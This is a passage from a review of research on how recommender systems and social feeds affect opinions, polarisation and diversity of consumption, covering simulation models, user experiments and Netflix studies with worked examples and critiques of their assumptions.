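The user in Rossi's model has no contact with other people. *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to a network of Friedkin-Johnsen users and adds the recommender as an extra contact that shows everyone the same item. Opinions and items lie between 0 and 1, and engagement falls with the squared distance between the item and each user's opinion. Sprenger and colleagues assume that the platform can work out opinions accurately from clicks and comments, so it does not misjudge anyone, as the platform in Rossi's model does.

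A simple strategy recommends the current average opinion, which gives the most engagement at that moment. A planning strategy uses full knowledge of the network to choose items that will bring users' opinions closer together, so that a single item suits more of them later. In 1,000 simulations of 20 users, the planning strategy always earned more engagement, but only slightly more.

In the sparsest networks, the recommender changed the average user's final opinion by only 0.5 per cent, but the largest individual change was over 90 per cent under both strategies. These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would have held without the recommender, so small changes to opinions near 0 look large. For example, a move from 0.02 to 0.038 is a 90 per cent change. The changes were much smaller in denser networks, where users hear more from each other.

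One example shows how a feed can spread an opinion that people would otherwise ignore. Five users hold opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and are barely stubborn. A sixth is at 0 and never moves, and none of the others listen to them. But the simple recommender includes the sixth user in its average, so its first item is at 0.585, below the opinions of all five. The item pulls them down, which lowers the average, and the next item pulls them down further.

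The planning recommender must show everyone the same item, and the sixth user will not move, so it gets the most engagement by bringing the other five closer to that user. Compared with the simple strategy, this reduced the long-run mismatch between item and opinions by 57 per cent and shifted opinions 24.9 per cent more on average. Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real platform could identify such a stubborn user well enough to do this. The simple recommender doesn't need to, so the drift it causes is the more realistic risk. As in other Friedkin-Johnsen networks, settled opinions stay within the range of the starting ones, whereas Rossi's articles are always at the extremes and can pull a user beyond their innate opinion.

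A platform could also include reducing polarisation in its goal. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) analyses a recommender that is rewarded for matching users' opinions and penalised for polarisation and several other effects, and examines when this goal gives a workable design and when it produces pathological opinion dynamics. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) describes a recommender, designed by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, that uses click data to balance engagement against polarisation. It is proven to remain stable when users follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

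### Moderate content and viral videos

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates 500 users watching an endless stream of short videos, as on TikTok. Each video takes one of a fixed number of stances, evenly spaced from −1 to +1. Users may like, dislike or ignore a video, and they are more likely to like one close to their own opinion. They watch longer when a video is on their side of the issue. The longer they watch, the more the video changes their opinion, so these users are less passive than those in Rossi's model.

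The recommender scores each stance for each user by how often the user liked videos taking that stance, how long they watched them, and the videos' share of everyone's recent likes. It then chooses a stance with probability proportional to exp(α × score). If two stances score 0.8 and 0.4, the first is about twice as likely to appear when α = 2, 16 times as likely when α = 7 and 1,300 times as likely when α = 18. A high α therefore acts like a low exploration rate in Rossi's model.

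Davidson and Ye first varied α with 21 stances available. When most users started near neutral, opinions became more polarised as α grew. Above α = 16, the average distance from the mean opinion rose by about 34 per cent and the average squared opinion by about 69 per cent. When the population started in two camps, it became slightly less polarised.

The number of stances mattered even more. These results are for α = 7.

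| Stances available | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| 2 (only the extremes) | Strong polarisation, with over 90 per cent of possible likes and watch time |
| 3 to 9 | Polarisation falls, especially with an odd number of stances, because neutral videos then exist and go viral |
| 11 or more | Little change, because most users get videos close to their starting opinion |

Rossi's model corresponds to the first row, so its strong effects depend partly on the absence of moderate articles. Davidson and Ye point out that when Lanzetti and colleagues (2023) allowed content of any stance, the recommender left the overall distribution of opinions unchanged. Real feeds contain many shades of opinion, which suggests they are closer to the last row, except on issues where nearly all posts take one of two opposing sides.

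Popularity also reduced polarisation. With 11 stances, polarisation rose when everyone's recent likes made up less than half of a video's score. Above half, one stance usually went viral and reached everyone. That stance was usually close to neutral, so opinions converged near the middle.

But much of this moderating effect comes from an artificial rule. The share of a video that a user watches is 1/(1 + exp(−5 × opinion × stance)), which is one half for a neutral video, whatever the user's opinion. A user who starts at 0.9 therefore moves to about 0.50 after one neutral video, but only to 0.88 after a video at −1, which they barely watch. Real users can skip neutral videos too, and Davidson and Ye list the fixed watch rate as a limitation. They also note that two camps could not each have their own viral video, because the recommender pooled likes from all users.

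### Feeds fitted to French political Twitter

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024), in *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society*, based their model on data from French political Twitter in autumn 2021. They placed each user on a circle according to whom the user retweeted, because the French parties formed a ring rather than a line from left to right. They released an earlier version in 2023 as *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society*.

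In the model, users change their opinion only when they retweet a post, moving part of the way towards its author. The researchers searched for the updating rule that best fitted the data and found the same linear form as in Deffuant's model. The chance of retweeting a post fell roughly exponentially as the difference in opinion grew, with no sharp confidence threshold. After a simulated month, over 75 per cent of the fitted opinions were within 0.05 of the observed ones. But this is weak evidence of persuasion, because the opinion scores came from retweets, so a user who retweets someone new will tend to appear to have changed their opinion.

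Chavalarias and colleagues simulated one month on the real network to compare a chronological feed with three versions of a machine-learning recommender. The recommender ranked posts from followed accounts by how likely the user was to share them.

| Feed | What the recommender uses | Exposure to negative posts | Opinion clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Time only | In proportion to what followed accounts post | Baseline |
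| Sentiment | Whether a post is negative, and how often the user shares negative posts | 26% more than in the chronological feed, on average | Same as chronological |
| Popularity | How often others share the post and its author, and how often the user shares that author | Higher than chronological | More uniform inside, and further apart |
| Both | All of the above | Higher than chronological | More uniform inside, and further apart |

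Popularity divided people in the French model but brought them together in Davidson and Ye's. The main difference is what the recommender counts as popularity. Davidson and Ye pooled everyone's likes, while the French model also used how often each user had shared a particular author, which was by far the most informative input. This makes the feed personal, because it keeps showing users the authors they already agree with.

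Who retweeted whom barely depended on the feed in this test, because the starting network already reflected years of Twitter's ranking. Chavalarias and colleagues therefore also simulated 25,000 users who started from an artificial network and unfollowed accounts they disagreed with. After two simulated months, the ranked feeds had divided both the network and users' opinions more than the chronological feed had.

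Ranking by engagement also changed who had influence. Users who posted only negative content were more than twice as common among the 1 per cent most retweeted accounts as in the whole population. They were over-represented even under the chronological feed, because users were more likely to read negative posts and so to share them. The ranked feeds exposed users to more negative content if they had even a slight bias towards it. Chavalarias and colleagues conclude that maximising engagement "necessarily" has these effects. That holds within their model, but they had no record of which posts Twitter showed users. They had to estimate this from retweets and quotes made when Twitter was already ranking posts.

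### When people with extreme views react more

Unlike a feed with a similarity bias, a feed that ranks posts by popularity adds up many people's reactions, so people who react more have more influence on the ranking. If people with extreme views like and share more than others, the posts they prefer will rank above those the majority prefers.

Suppose 60 moderate users click on a moderate article and 40 strongly left-wing users click on a strongly left-wing one. By clicks alone, the moderate article leads. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the moderates and 50 per cent of the left-wing users also like or share their article, which gives the moderate article 18 reactions and the left-wing one 20. If each click earns one point and each reaction earns h points, the scores are 60 + 18h and 40 + 20h, so the left-wing article takes the lead once h is above 10. The moderates then find it at the top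 of their feed, and some will click on it simply because it is there. With a similarity bias, the moderates would keep seeing the moderate article first, however active the left-wing users were.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a model of this process and tested it with human participants. Users and news articles each have one of five stances, from −2 (extreme left) to +2 (extreme right). Users arrive one at a time, and each sees ten articles about the same event. The chance that a user clicks on an article is proportional to

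β^(10 − position) × (preference for the article's stance)

The number β measures position bias, the tendency to click on articles near the top. After clicking, the user may "highlight" the article by liking or sharing it, with a probability that depends on the user's and the article's stances. The article's popularity rises by 1 for a click, or by 1 + h for a click with a highlight.

The platform keeps separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing users. A click raises the article's popularity in the user's own group, and by 1 − P times as much in the other two. When P = 0, everyone sees the same ranking, and when P = 1, each group's ranking depends only on its own members' clicks.

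### The experiment with a fixed list

To set the model's parameters, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 432 US residents online in May and June 2025, balanced by gender and political affiliation. For each of four topics (gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change), participants stated their own stance, saw ten headlines in random order, each labelled left, centre or right, and had to click on one. They then saw the article and reported whether they would like it, share it, do both or do nothing on social media. Nobody's choices affected the list that others saw.

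The results supported three assumptions of the model:

- Position mattered modestly. The estimate of β was 1.09, so an article at the top was about 2.2 times as likely to attract a click as the same article in tenth place.
- People preferred their own side. Centrists chose centrist articles about twice as often as chance would predict, and people with extreme views chose articles with the same stance about 1.5 times as often.
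- People with extreme views reacted more. About 50 per cent of extreme-left and 47 per cent of extreme-right participants highlighted the article they had clicked, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of moderates and centrists.

### Four simulated rankings

D'Ignazi and colleagues then simulated 250 users per ranking, with 1,000 runs for each setting. They used two measures, which describe users' clicks rather than their beliefs. Extremism is the average distance of the clicked articles from the centre, and audience polarisation is the average stance of the articles that right-wing users clicked minus the average for left-wing users.

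| Personalisation P | Highlight bonus h | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Lowest extremism and polarisation |
| 0 | 100 | Both higher |
| 1 | 0 | More polarisation than with the bonus alone, and similar or higher extremism |
| 1 | 100 | Highest extremism and polarisation on all four topics |

Both measures rose steadily as either setting increased, and personalisation had the stronger effect. Clicks on immigration and climate change were already polarised under the neutral ranking, so the bonus changed them less than it changed clicks on gender policies and vaccination.

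A bonus of 100 is extreme, since it makes one highlighted click count as much as 101 ordinary ones. Under X's August 2026 weights, a like counts only 1.25 times as much as opening a post, a repost 2.5 times as much and copying the link 50 times as much. The comparison is rough because X's weights apply to predicted reactions, not past ones, but it suggests that a bonus for likes alone would have a much smaller effect than the bonus in the simulations.

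### The experiment with live rankings

In the second experiment, participants' own clicks and highlights updated the rankings. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared the neutral ranking (P = 0, h = 0) with the fully personalised one that rewarded highlights (P = 1, h = 100). They ran three separate rankings for each combination of topic and setting, 24 in all. The 1,534 participants produced about 253 interactions per ranking. The researchers discarded roughly the first 50 interactions in each, because the initial random order still affected them.

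The table shows where articles ended up on average, with 1 as the top of the list and 10 as the bottom.

| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, same for everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-wing users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centrist users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
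| Personalised, right-wing users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles led the neutral ranking. For right-wing participants, the personalised ranking moved extreme-right articles from near the bottom to the top. With β = 1.09, a move from position 7.7 to position 3.2 makes a click about 1.5 times as likely, without accounting for changes in the other articles. The effect was weaker on the left, where moderate articles still ranked above extreme ones.

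Left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often than under the neutral ranking, and on centrist articles about 15 to 20 per cent less often. Centrist participants' choices did not change significantly. Across all participants, clicks on articles that matched their own stance rose by 13 per cent. Extremism rose on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change, and polarisation rose on every topic except gender policies.

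The simulations predicted these patterns well, with a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and observed values for both measures across the eight combinations of topic and setting. This supports the model's account of how rankings and clicks influence each other, at least under these conditions.

The significance tests treated clicks as independent, although each click affects the ranking that later participants see. Grouping clicks into blocks of 10 to 50 gave the same pattern, but a comparison of whole rankings could not reach significance with only three rankings per topic and setting. The live experiment changed personalisation and the highlight bonus together, so only the simulations separate their effects. The experiment also leaves open whether extreme views alone explain the higher activity, because some people who called themselves moderate in general took an extreme position on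 a particular topic.

The loop also differs from the one in Rossi's model. Each participant saw one list per topic, so the ranking could not learn from a person's clicks and then change that person's opinion. Instead, earlier participants' reactions changed what later ones saw. The platform also did not have to infer anyone's stance, because participants had stated it. The experiment shows that rewarding reactions and separating audiences can change what people choose to read within a few hundred interactions, but it did not measure whether their opinions changed. D'Ignazi and colleagues expect a weaker effect on platforms where people with extreme views account for less of the activity, and suggest testing this on Wikipedia, Reddit and Bluesky.

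## Loss of diversity within one person's feed and across the population

Critics who say that feeds reduce diversity may mean that each person sees a narrower range of things (lower within-user diversity) or that different people see the same things (lower across-user diversity). A recommender can reduce one kind of diversity while increasing the other. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, measured within-user diversity as the average variance of the items each person consumes, and across-user diversity as the variance of people's averages.

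The table shows an invented example in which two people each watch two films scored from 0 (pure comedy) to 1 (pure horror).

| Each person's feed | People's feeds | Person 1 | Person 2 | Within-user diversity | Across-user diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Alike (homogenisation) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Narrow | Different (filter bubbles) | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
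| Broad | Alike | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Broad | Different | 0, 0.8 | 0.2, 1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Anwar and colleagues define the strength of the filter bubble effect as across-user diversity divided by within-user diversity. The ratio is 9 when feeds are narrow and different, and close to 0 in the other three rows. A platform can therefore lower the ratio by showing everyone the same two films. In their simulations, recommenders that relied on past consumption similarly reduced the filter bubble effect by pushing users towards blockbusters, which made users more alike but hardly changed each person's own range. Another recommender, which listed the most popular items in every genre, widened each person's range but also made users more alike.

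### Users who narrow their own choices

People can also narrow their consumption on their own. Earlier research on film ratings found that users watched increasingly similar films over time even when they did not follow recommendations. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) presents a model to explain why.

In the simulations, 200 items sit on a ring, with similar items next to each other. Each user tries 20 of them in sequence, always choosing the untried item that looks best at that moment. An item's value has a personal part, which differs between users, and a common part, which is the same for everyone. Users learn an item's value only by trying it, which also helps them estimate the values of similar items. If the values of neighbouring items have correlation ρ, what users learn carries over to an item d steps away with strength ρ^d.

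Suppose there are only four items, numbered 0 to 3 around the ring, with ρ = 0.5, and a user expects each to be worth 0. The user tries item 0 and finds it is worth 0.5. They now expect 0.25 from its neighbours, items 1 and 3, and 0.125 from item 2 on the far side, so they pick a neighbour. If item 0 had been worth −0.5, the neighbours would look worse than item 2, and a user who cared only about expected value would cross the ring. However, the user is also less uncertain about the neighbours, so someone who dislikes risk enough will stay close to item 0 even after a bad experience.

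The recommender in this model hides nothing. It combines the common part of every item's value with the user's own beliefs, and the common part draws users away from familiar items towards the same item. Suppose item 2 has a common value of 0.3 and the other items have none. A user who liked item 0 now expects 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.425 from item 2 and crosses the ring to try it. A user who started with item 1 or item 3 and liked it just as much expects 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 from item 2 and also chooses it.

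Aridor and colleagues simulated 100 populations of 100 users for each combination of settings. Without recommendations, users' successive choices tended to get closer together over time. This narrowing disappeared when ρ was 0, because users then learned nothing about an item's neighbours by trying it. With recommendations, users explored more widely, but any two users had more items in common.

Some narrowing reflects good judgement. When similar items had similar values, even users who knew exactly what they would enjoy chose items fairly close together. Among users who did not mind risk and had no recommender, those with the most varied consumption tended to be worse off, because they kept switching to different items after disappointments.

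The model unrealistically assumes that the recommender knows every item's common value from the start, without having to learn it from clicks. The recommender's benefit for within-user diversity also depends on users having first narrowed their own choices, which may be why Anwar and colleagues found no such benefit. Users in their model form an independent impression of each item and do not learn about it from similar ones, so they narrow their choices less on their own.

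### Two ways to measure narrowing

Noordeh, Levin and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020). They used film ratings from the MovieLens site to simulate collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on many users' ratings. Prolonged exposure to the recommendations substantially narrowed the range of content each user received, and users found it hard to escape this narrowing by changing only their own ratings.

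The studies may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Aridor and colleagues compared users with and without a recommender, whereas Noordeh and colleagues emphasise how users change with continued exposure. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons in one model. The simulations started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of Last.fm, a music service. In each simulation, users took a fixed share of their choices from the recommendations and made the rest themselves, and the recommender was periodically retrained on the resulting choices.

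In simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, each user's consumption became less varied over time at any fixed level of reliance on recommendations. This happened with every recommender they tested, on both datasets. At the end of the simulations, users who had followed more recommendations often had more varied consumption than those who had followed fewer, but the researchers call this apparent gain in diversity "illusory" because each user's variety had fallen.

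Recommendations can widen a user's consumption at every point in time even though it narrows as time passes. For example, a user's variety might fall from 10 categories to 6 with few recommendations, and from 12 to 8 with many. Comparing levels of use, rather than points in time, isolates the recommender's effect. Part of the decline over time may come from the model's assumption that 40 per cent of the items users consider on their own come from their past favourites. Across the population, following more recommendations often concentrated demand on popular items, though this varied with the recommender and the dataset.

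### When overall shares stay level

A population can also keep its mix of opinions while its members stop seeing one of them. In Perra and Rocha's two-opinion model, the feed that showed matching opinions first shrank a minority but left an even split unchanged. Perra and Rocha compared several networks of 100,000 users to see where like-minded people gathered.

| Network | Minority share after 500 steps with the matching feed, from 20% | Clusters of like-minded friends, from an even split |
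|---|---|---|
| Random links, similar numbers of friends | 6% | A few small ones, only with the matching feed |
| Random links, some users with very many friends | 8% | About as many as at the start |
| Grid, where each user is linked to four neighbours | 9% | Some |
| Ring, where a user's friends often know each other | 9% | Many |

Echo chambers depended more on who knew whom than on the feed. In the ring networks, clusters formed with every feed. When feeds showed five posts instead of 20, the random and chronological feeds produced stronger clusters than the matching feed. The matching feed still showed users in a local minority posts from friends who agreed with them, which kept their neighbourhoods from becoming uniform.

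These clusters also protected the minority opinion. When it started at 20 per cent, neighbourhoods dominated by it became about 100 times as common in the ring networks and about six times as common on the grid. More people kept the minority opinion in these networks than in the random network, where its holders were scattered among opponents.

Clusters also slowed the spread of an opinion that a platform promoted to everyone. When Perra and Rocha replaced 10 per cent of the posts in every feed with the minority opinion, almost the whole population adopted it within 500 steps. Random feeds spread it fastest. When the platform replaced only 5 per cent of posts, the matching feed slowed the change, especially in networks where clusters could form. Narrowing each person's feed thus helped to preserve diversity across the population, as the biased feed did against a single extremist outlet in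 Pansanella and colleagues' model.

Perra and Rocha acknowledge that the users in their model never unfollow anyone and don't resist changing their minds. They expect unfollowing to strengthen opinion bubbles, and resistance to delay changes in the overall opinion shares.

### Individual changes that surveys can miss

A recommender can change many people's opinions without changing the distribution of opinions. Suppose four people start with the opinions below, and the recommender repeatedly shows each of them one opinion until they adopt it.

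| Person | Opinion before | Repeated recommendation | Opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each person has moved by 0.4 and changed sides, but surveys taken before and after would find the same four opinions, with half the population on each side. Most opinion polls use a new sample each time, so they would miss the change. A panel survey, which follows the same people over time, would detect it, but would need a comparison group to show that the recommender was responsible.

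Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, analysed this effect in a large population of Friedkin-Johnsen users. The recommender first shows each user a random opinion. It then repeats whichever recommendation has earned the best reaction so far, and tries a new random one at fixed intervals. If it never tries a new one, a user with innate opinion s who first saw u settles at

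x = w × s + (1 − w) × u, where w = a/(1 − b)

As in Rossi's model, a is the weight of the innate opinion and b the weight of the current one. In the four-person example a is 0, so each person's opinion ends up equal to the recommendation.

Stubbornness makes the effect easier to detect. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, w is one-third. If innate opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve, the formula implies that the standard deviation of opinions falls by about a quarter, which a large survey could detect. The typical person's opinion moves much further, by about 94 per cent of the original standard deviation. In simulations with little or no stubbornness, Lanzetti and colleagues found that the settings that moved individuals most tended to change the distribution least. This pattern disappeared as users became more stubborn. Friedkin and Johnsen's experiments suggest that people stay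 partly attached to their first opinion, so it is probably an extreme case for individuals' opinions to shift while the survey distribution stays the same.

If the recommender instead shows a new random opinion in every round, each user sees the whole range of opinions, but the users become more alike. This happens because each user averages many random recommendations, and these averages differ much less than the recommendations do. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, the standard deviation of users' opinions settles at a third of the recommendations' standard deviation.

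### Tastes that grow stronger with exposure

The users in Lanzetti's model move towards whatever they see. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, assumed instead that exposure strengthens both likes and dislikes. Their recommender uses matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers and multiplies the two lists to obtain a score. A score of 0 means that the user is equally likely to like or ignore the item, and higher scores mean a higher chance of a like:

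predicted chance of a like = 1/(1 + exp(−score))

The key assumption is that users react more strongly than the recommender predicts. The true chance of a like is higher than predicted if an item's score is positive, and lower if it is negative. For a user of medium sensitivity (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), an item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted chance of 62 per cent and a true chance of 79 per cent. The extra likes cause the recommender to raise the score, but the true chance then exceeds the new prediction as well. At a score of 2, the gap is only about half a percentage point, so the score grows more slowly.

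Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, on average, the user's estimated preferences become stronger in every round. The system can stay unchanged only if the user has no preferences, and even a slight preference moves it away from that state. The proof requires the items to vary in every feature the recommender tracks.

This conclusion depends heavily on how users are assumed to react to recommendations. If they reacted exactly as predicted, the recommender's scores would not change on average, and nothing would be amplified. In the simulations, feeds also narrow faster for more sensitive users. How much a feed narrows therefore depends on how easily exposure changes a person's tastes, which Kalimeris and colleagues assumed rather than measured.

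Researchers ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations with users for whom more than a quarter of the videos shown over a week were likely to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For three weeks, the platform multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 users and left them unchanged for another 37,000. The first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent. The experiment could not show whether the feed had strengthened these users' taste for such videos.

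### When users split into groups and when they converge

Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*, studied user-user collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. They varied the weight given to the most similar users (similarity bias) and to the best-rated items (popularity bias). Depending on these biases, the population reached disorder, consensus or polarisation, in which users split into groups that each focused on a single item. Between disorder and polarisation, they found a range of bias values for which recommendations were personalised without creating filter bubbles. Their model also reproduced the behaviour of Last.fm users well.

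The effect on diversity also depends on the algorithm. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), De Marzo and colleagues found that user-user collaborative filtering made users very similar to each other but increased the variety of items they clicked on, compared with having no algorithm. Matrix factorisation polarised the population instead. The user-user result matches that of Aridor and colleagues, whose recommender works differently.

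Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, combined personalisation, social contacts and confirmation bias in one model. They describe two traps. In the echo chamber trap, each user's recommendations cover fewer and fewer categories, and in the homogenisation trap, users' interests become more alike. Users react positively to an item with probability

(1 + m)^c / ((1 + m)^c + (1 − m)^c)

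The variable m measures how well an item matches the user's interests, from −1 to 1, and c is the strength of confirmation bias. For an item with m = 0.5, the chance that the user reacts positively is 50 per cent when c = 0, 75 per cent when c = 1 and 99.6 per cent when c = 5.

Tang and colleagues' proofs are more limited than their claim that both traps "will inevitably occur". They assume that the recommender ignores social contacts and that users have no general tendency to react positively or negatively. For two users to become more alike, they must already share a strong enough interest in one category. The proof that they continue to converge applies only if that category has the most items on the platform.

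In simulations based on Ciao and Epinions, two datasets of ratings and social links, users formed uniform clusters that were far apart. People can therefore become more like their own group and less like everyone else at the same time. Stronger confirmation bias intensified both effects.

Tang and colleagues then tested remedies. One re-ranked each list to favour categories not already on it. Another gave less weight to contacts with very concentrated interests when the recommender drew on a user's contacts. The table shows the changes compared with the original recommender.

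| Remedy | Dataset | Variety of categories in each list | Distance between connected users | Match with users' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking each list | Ciao | +15% | +1% | −1% |
| Re-ranking each list | Epinions | +7% | −4% | +3% |
| Less weight for extreme contacts | Ciao | +5% | +7% | −8% |
| Less weight for extreme contacts | Epinions | +12% | +31% | −5% |

Re-ranking made individual lists more varied but did little to make connected users less alike, and on Epinions they became slightly more alike. A platform that wants diversity both within each list and between users may need to change more than the order of each list.

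### What people watch and read on real services

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed diversity of consumption in a Netflix experiment with 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced during the period.

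Concentration was measured as the sum of each title's squared share of recommendations or plays. For plays, this equals the chance that two randomly chosen plays are of the same title.

| Measure | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
| Total plays per user | +0.62% |
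| Hours viewed per user | +0.37% |

Viewing shifted from the most popular 5 per cent of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half gained almost nothing. The researchers, who all worked at Netflix, explain that a recommender suggests popular titles when it is unsure what a person likes. Better recommenders need less data to recognise individual tastes, but the least popular titles still generate too little data.

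This helps reconcile the experiment with the 2019 model. The recommender in that model could learn only what users had in common, so it drew them towards the same items. Netflix's improvements helped its recommender identify differences between users, so plays became slightly less concentrated. However, the experiment measured 60 days of improvements to a system that was already personalised, so it does not show what would happen without personalisation. A higher number of titles also does not prove that users' interests broadened, since someone could watch more thrillers and nothing else.

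*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender. Its model of viewing choices uses data on about 2 million US users over 35 days in early 2025.

| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
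| Matrix factorisation, the leading method around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Random recommendations would make viewing only slightly less concentrated and would greatly reduce engagement. Older personalisation would concentrate viewing almost as much as a list of hits, so knowing that a system is personalised tells us little about diversity unless we also know how well it recognises individual tastes. These are estimates from a model, but its predictions of how viewers switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment.

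Netflix's figures concern entertainment, and its concentration measures count two very similar films as different titles. For news, a different problem is that people click on only a small part of what they see. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares a news recommender's logs of what it showed users with logs of what they clicked. It measures diversity by entropy, which is higher when articles are spread more evenly over categories. Across all users, entropy was 0.835 for recommended articles and 0.540 for clicked ones.

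Much of such a gap can arise because people click on fewer articles than they see, and five clicked articles will usually cover fewer categories than the 100 they were chosen from. The audit therefore compared each user's clicks with a random sample of the same number of their recommendations. Among users with at least five clicks, the remaining gap was 0.032, which was still statistically distinguishable from zero. Users' clicks thus covered a slightly narrower range of categories than their recommendations, but the difference was far smaller than in the raw logs.

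## What changes when users choose what influences them

Most users in these models are passive, but "passive" covers several different assumptions. A user can be active by scrolling past half of their feed, deleting the app, or skipping a funny video to avoid being shown fifty more like it. Each of these changes a different part of the feedback loop, so a prediction that holds for one may fail for another.

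### Four assumptions about passive users

A fully passive user fits four descriptions:

1. Everything they see influences them. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, a headline shifts the user's opinion whether or not they click on it.
2. They click by a fixed rule. The chance of a click may depend on how close an item is to their opinion, but they never decide to click less.
3. They never cut back, mute or unfollow anyone, leave, or look for information elsewhere.
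4. They never try to train the recommender. They click on what appeals to them now and ignore what the click will do to their future feed.

Some earlier models already drop one of these assumptions. In bounded-confidence models, people disregard opinions far from their own, so a population can split even without a recommender. The consumers simulated by Aridor and colleagues narrow their own choices. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, drop the first three. In their model, users' opinions change only in response to items they click on, and users click less when their opinions have drifted too far.

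*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) and *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) drop the fourth assumption by modelling users who choose their clicks with future recommendations in mind. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) does the same for users who struggle to resist tempting content.

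In the table, "yes" means that the model contains the assumption.

| Model | Everything shown has influence | Fixed clicking rule | User never cuts back or leaves | User never trains the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perra and Rocha | Yes | No clicks | Yes | Yes |
| Chitra and Musco | Yes | No clicks | Yes | Yes |
| Sîrbu and colleagues | No, only opinions within ε | No clicks | Yes | Yes |
| Rossi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
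| Davidson and Ye | Partly, as longer viewing has more influence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chavalarias and colleagues | No, only shared posts | Yes | Users unfollow in one simulation | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | No, only posts within the threshold | No clicks | No, users unfollow | Yes |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | No, only clicked items | No | No, users click less or stop | Yes |
| Haupt and colleagues | Tastes are fixed | No | Yes | No |
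| Cen and colleagues | Tastes are fixed | No | Yes | No |
| Shirali | Tastes are fixed | No | Yes | No |

No model in the table has a user who trains the feed and whose opinion also changes. The theory of strategic users therefore covers only feeds and clicks, and any effect on opinions is an inference.

### Users who click less when their opinions drift

The user of Mollabagher and Naghizadeh follows two updating rules. After a click, the opinion changes as in the model of Rossi and colleagues, to a weighted average of the innate opinion s (weight a), the current opinion x(t) (weight b) and the opinion in the item (the remaining weight). Without a click, the item drops out and the other two weights grow in proportion until they add up to 1:

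x(t+1) = (a × s + b × x(t)) / (a + b)

Repeating the second rule brings the user back to their innate opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify this with hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change. They also assume that a is at least as large as b, which makes the return fairly quick.

The user divides time into equal blocks, and in each block clicks on every item for a while and then ignores the rest. Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, the user's innate opinion is −1, and the platform always shows items at +1. Three ways of clicking lead to different results.

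| Clicking policy | What the user does | Long-run opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Clicks on every item | About −0.14 |
| Decreasing | Clicks on fewer items in each block, and finally on none | −1 |
| Adaptive, with a tolerance of 0.3 | Clicks on fewer items after any block that ends 0.3 or more from −1 | At or below −0.7 at the end of each block |

The first figure is the opinion that the clicking rule leaves unchanged, (0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1)/(1 − 0.3), or about −0.14. A user who started firmly opposed, at −1, has moved 43 per cent of the way to full support. The other two policies prevent this, so the passive user is persuaded only on the assumption that they keep clicking.

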